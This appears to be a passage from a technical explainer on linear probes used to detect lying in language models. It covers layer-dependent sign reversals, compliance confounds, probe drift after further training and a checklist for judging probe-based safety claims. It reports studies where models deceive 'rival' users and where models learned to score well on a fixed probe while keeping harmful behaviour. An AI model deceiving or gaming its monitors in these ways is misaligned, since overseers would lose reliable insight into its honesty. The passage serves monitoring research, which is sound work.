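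But flipping the sign doesn't repair the monitor, because it would lower the score on the Convincing Game from 0.84 to 0.16. Choosing the right sign requires labelled examples of the kind of lie the monitor is meant to detect.

The evidence for the reversal is limited, since Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and ran no significance tests. Four other types of probe also scored between 0.31 and 0.38 at the deeper layer, but they were trained on the same data, so flaws in that data could have affected them all. In Gemma-2-27B, at about the same relative depth, the logistic probe scored 0.48 on this dataset, which is close to guessing rather than a reversal.

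### Telling a reversal from a change of data

A probe can also score below 0.5 because of ordinary dataset shift, where the test examples differ from the training examples in a way that makes it misclassify them. Drift between layers can't explain the Knowledge Report results, which were far below chance at both depths. The Choice results are harder to interpret because the data were the same at both depths and only the layer changed.

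Dataset shift can still produce a sign that changes with depth, provided the misleading feature is stronger at some layers than at others. In the two-feature example, the answer feature could be any feature that correlates with lying in the training data but with honesty in the test data. If that feature is strong at both depths, the AUROC is low at both. If it grows with depth, the AUROC starts above 0.5 and ends below it.

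Lie-detection probes may track compliance with instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false answer follows it. For example, the model must put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct number appears in round brackets. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tested scored below chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39, mostly because they had learned to detect compliance rather than honesty. The exception scored 0.956, but its sign tended to be inverted on other tests.

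The probe trained on DolusChat scored 0.03 on this test, and Moustafa and colleagues used the same dataset for part of their training, so compliance could explain some of their low scores. A model that denies having hazardous knowledge is doing what safety training encourages, so a probe that tracks compliance with safety training would rank the denial as honest. But if the probe tracks compliance with the user's request, it should rank the denial as dishonest, so this explanation needs testing.

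The most direct test is to make the suspected feature equally common among lies and honest answers, then score the same probe again at both depths. If the deep-layer AUROC rises above 0.5, the feature was distorting the probe's scores. If it stays below 0.5, the lies themselves are probably represented differently at that layer. It also helps to measure the signed cosine between the training direction and a direction computed from the test data at each layer, along with the noise floor.

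von Klinski and colleagues fixed the problem in the training data. They added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test. It was designed to pass that test, but it also scored 0.976 on a separate one, where true and false answers both appeared under prompts to play characters such as a flat-earther.

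### Reusing a probe after further training

Further training can also change a direction, so a probe that worked at one layer may fail there after an update. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version that someone else had trained on maths problems by reinforcement learning. At each of the 28 layers in both models, Nabi computed the direction that separates reasoning questions from factual ones.

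The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45. It was high in the earliest layers, fell to 0.17 near layer 15 and then partly recovered. Newly trained probes still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, so the information remained in the activations.

Nabi didn't run the old probes on the new model, and the cosine alone doesn't determine how well they would work. If the class means were six standard deviations apart and the examples scattered equally in all directions, a probe whose cosine with the new direction is 0.45 would keep 2.7 standard deviations of separation, for an AUROC of 0.97. At a cosine of 0.17, the AUROC would be about 0.77. So the same update could leave a probe usable at one layer and unreliable at another.

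Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to a chat version of each model and to a version trained on another model's reasoning. The directions turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The reasoning training turned directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts.

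Reinforcement learning doesn't always change activations much. In a preliminary check of models trained by reinforcement learning alone, Tsatsos found cosines of at least 0.9998 between activations for the same prompt before and after training. Nabi's cosine at the final layer was 0.49. Different amounts of training, or other steps in the history of Nabi's checkpoint, may have contributed to the difference. The choice of prompts can also affect the results. Without rescaling the coordinates to limit the effect of outlier dimensions, Tsatsos got cosines between safety directions that ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across prompt samples in a single model family.

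An old alarm threshold may no longer work even if the AUROC is stable. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms for 29 to 42% of prompts in the base models. The same probes at the same threshold raised false alarms for 38 to 68% in the models trained on reasoning.

Other updates break probes almost completely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Using the affine map requires keeping the old model, running the same texts through both versions and fitting the map at the layer the probe reads.

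The old probe is least trustworthy when training used its score as a target. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models quickly learned to score well on a fixed probe while keeping the harmful behaviour.

### Which layer suits which claim

Testing whether a model represents the truth calls for a different layer than testing whether it will state the truth. To show that the model represents the truth, a probe has to rank statements by truth even when the model lies about them. A middle layer is usually best for this, after the model has computed whether a statement is true but before its answer dominates the activations. Training the probe on both honest and lying examples makes the result depend less on choosing exactly the right layer.

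Probing very early layers can give a false negative. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), truth probes on Gemma-2-9B were never more than 53.3% accurate in the first ten layers, whether the prompt was truthful, neutral or deceptive. Early layers can also give a misleading positive. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7, the direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for the general truth direction. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more.

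For the second claim, a late layer is more useful because its activations are closer to the output and reflect the answer the model is about to give. Telling whether that answer will be true also requires a separate reading of the truth to compare it with. If a middle layer represents a statement as true and a late layer points to the answer "False", the model is probably about to contradict what it represents. If the two layers agree, the model will probably say what it represents as true, although that may still be wrong.

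The layer where a probe starts to follow the model's answer instead of the truth has to be found for each model and task, and sometimes there is no such layer. In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.000 on rival trials at layers 18 to 21 of one Llama-3.1-8B model, and 0.056 at layer 32. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, but their final-layer probes still ranked the truth correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

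### How to check a safety claim that rests on probes

1. **Ask what the claim is about.** The model may represent something, be about to say it, or use it to produce the answer. A probe score can support the first two but not the third.

2. **Ask for the whole layer curve.** One well-tested layer can show that information is present, but showing that it is absent requires looking at every layer. A curve that falls to 0.5 and stays there suggests that the probe has lost its signal, while one that passes through 0.5 on its way to 0.1 suggests a reversal.

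3. **Ask how the developer fixed the layer, and on what data.** von Klinski and colleagues planned to use the earliest layer with the highest validation score. For two of the probes this would have selected layers 4 and 5, so they chose by performance on a separate role-play dataset instead and used layers 22 and 36. They disclosed the change and said that it favoured those probes. Without that disclosure, a reader couldn't tell a sensible correction from a search for a good result.

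4. **Check nearby layers.** *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives its main results at one layer per model but also shows the curves for every layer. Its measure of how training a model to play a persona shifts its truth scores stayed positive across the late layers where truth is readable, not only at the chosen layer. A result that disappears two layers away may be due to chance.

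5. **Ask for signed scores on new kinds of data, one dataset at a time.** Absolute values and averages both hide reversals. The data should include actual lies, and also cases where a likely shortcut, such as compliance, points the wrong way. If the probe will raise alarms, ask for the false-alarm rate at the threshold it will use.

6. **When comparing prompts or versions of a model, ask for both the old probe and a retrained one.** Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts in one Llama model without changing its weights. On one prompt, a retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe carried over from another prompt had 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials. A retrained probe can differ because the activations changed or because training settled on a different direction, and the old probe helps to separate the two.

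7. **If the claim is about what the model uses, ask for a causal test at that layer.** In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma model, steering with the direction that detected the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful. In another Gemma model, which was only instructed to deceive, steering at layer 32 with the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 0.16 and 0.93 on trials where the bit was 1. The better truth detector moved it only between 0.37 and 0.52.
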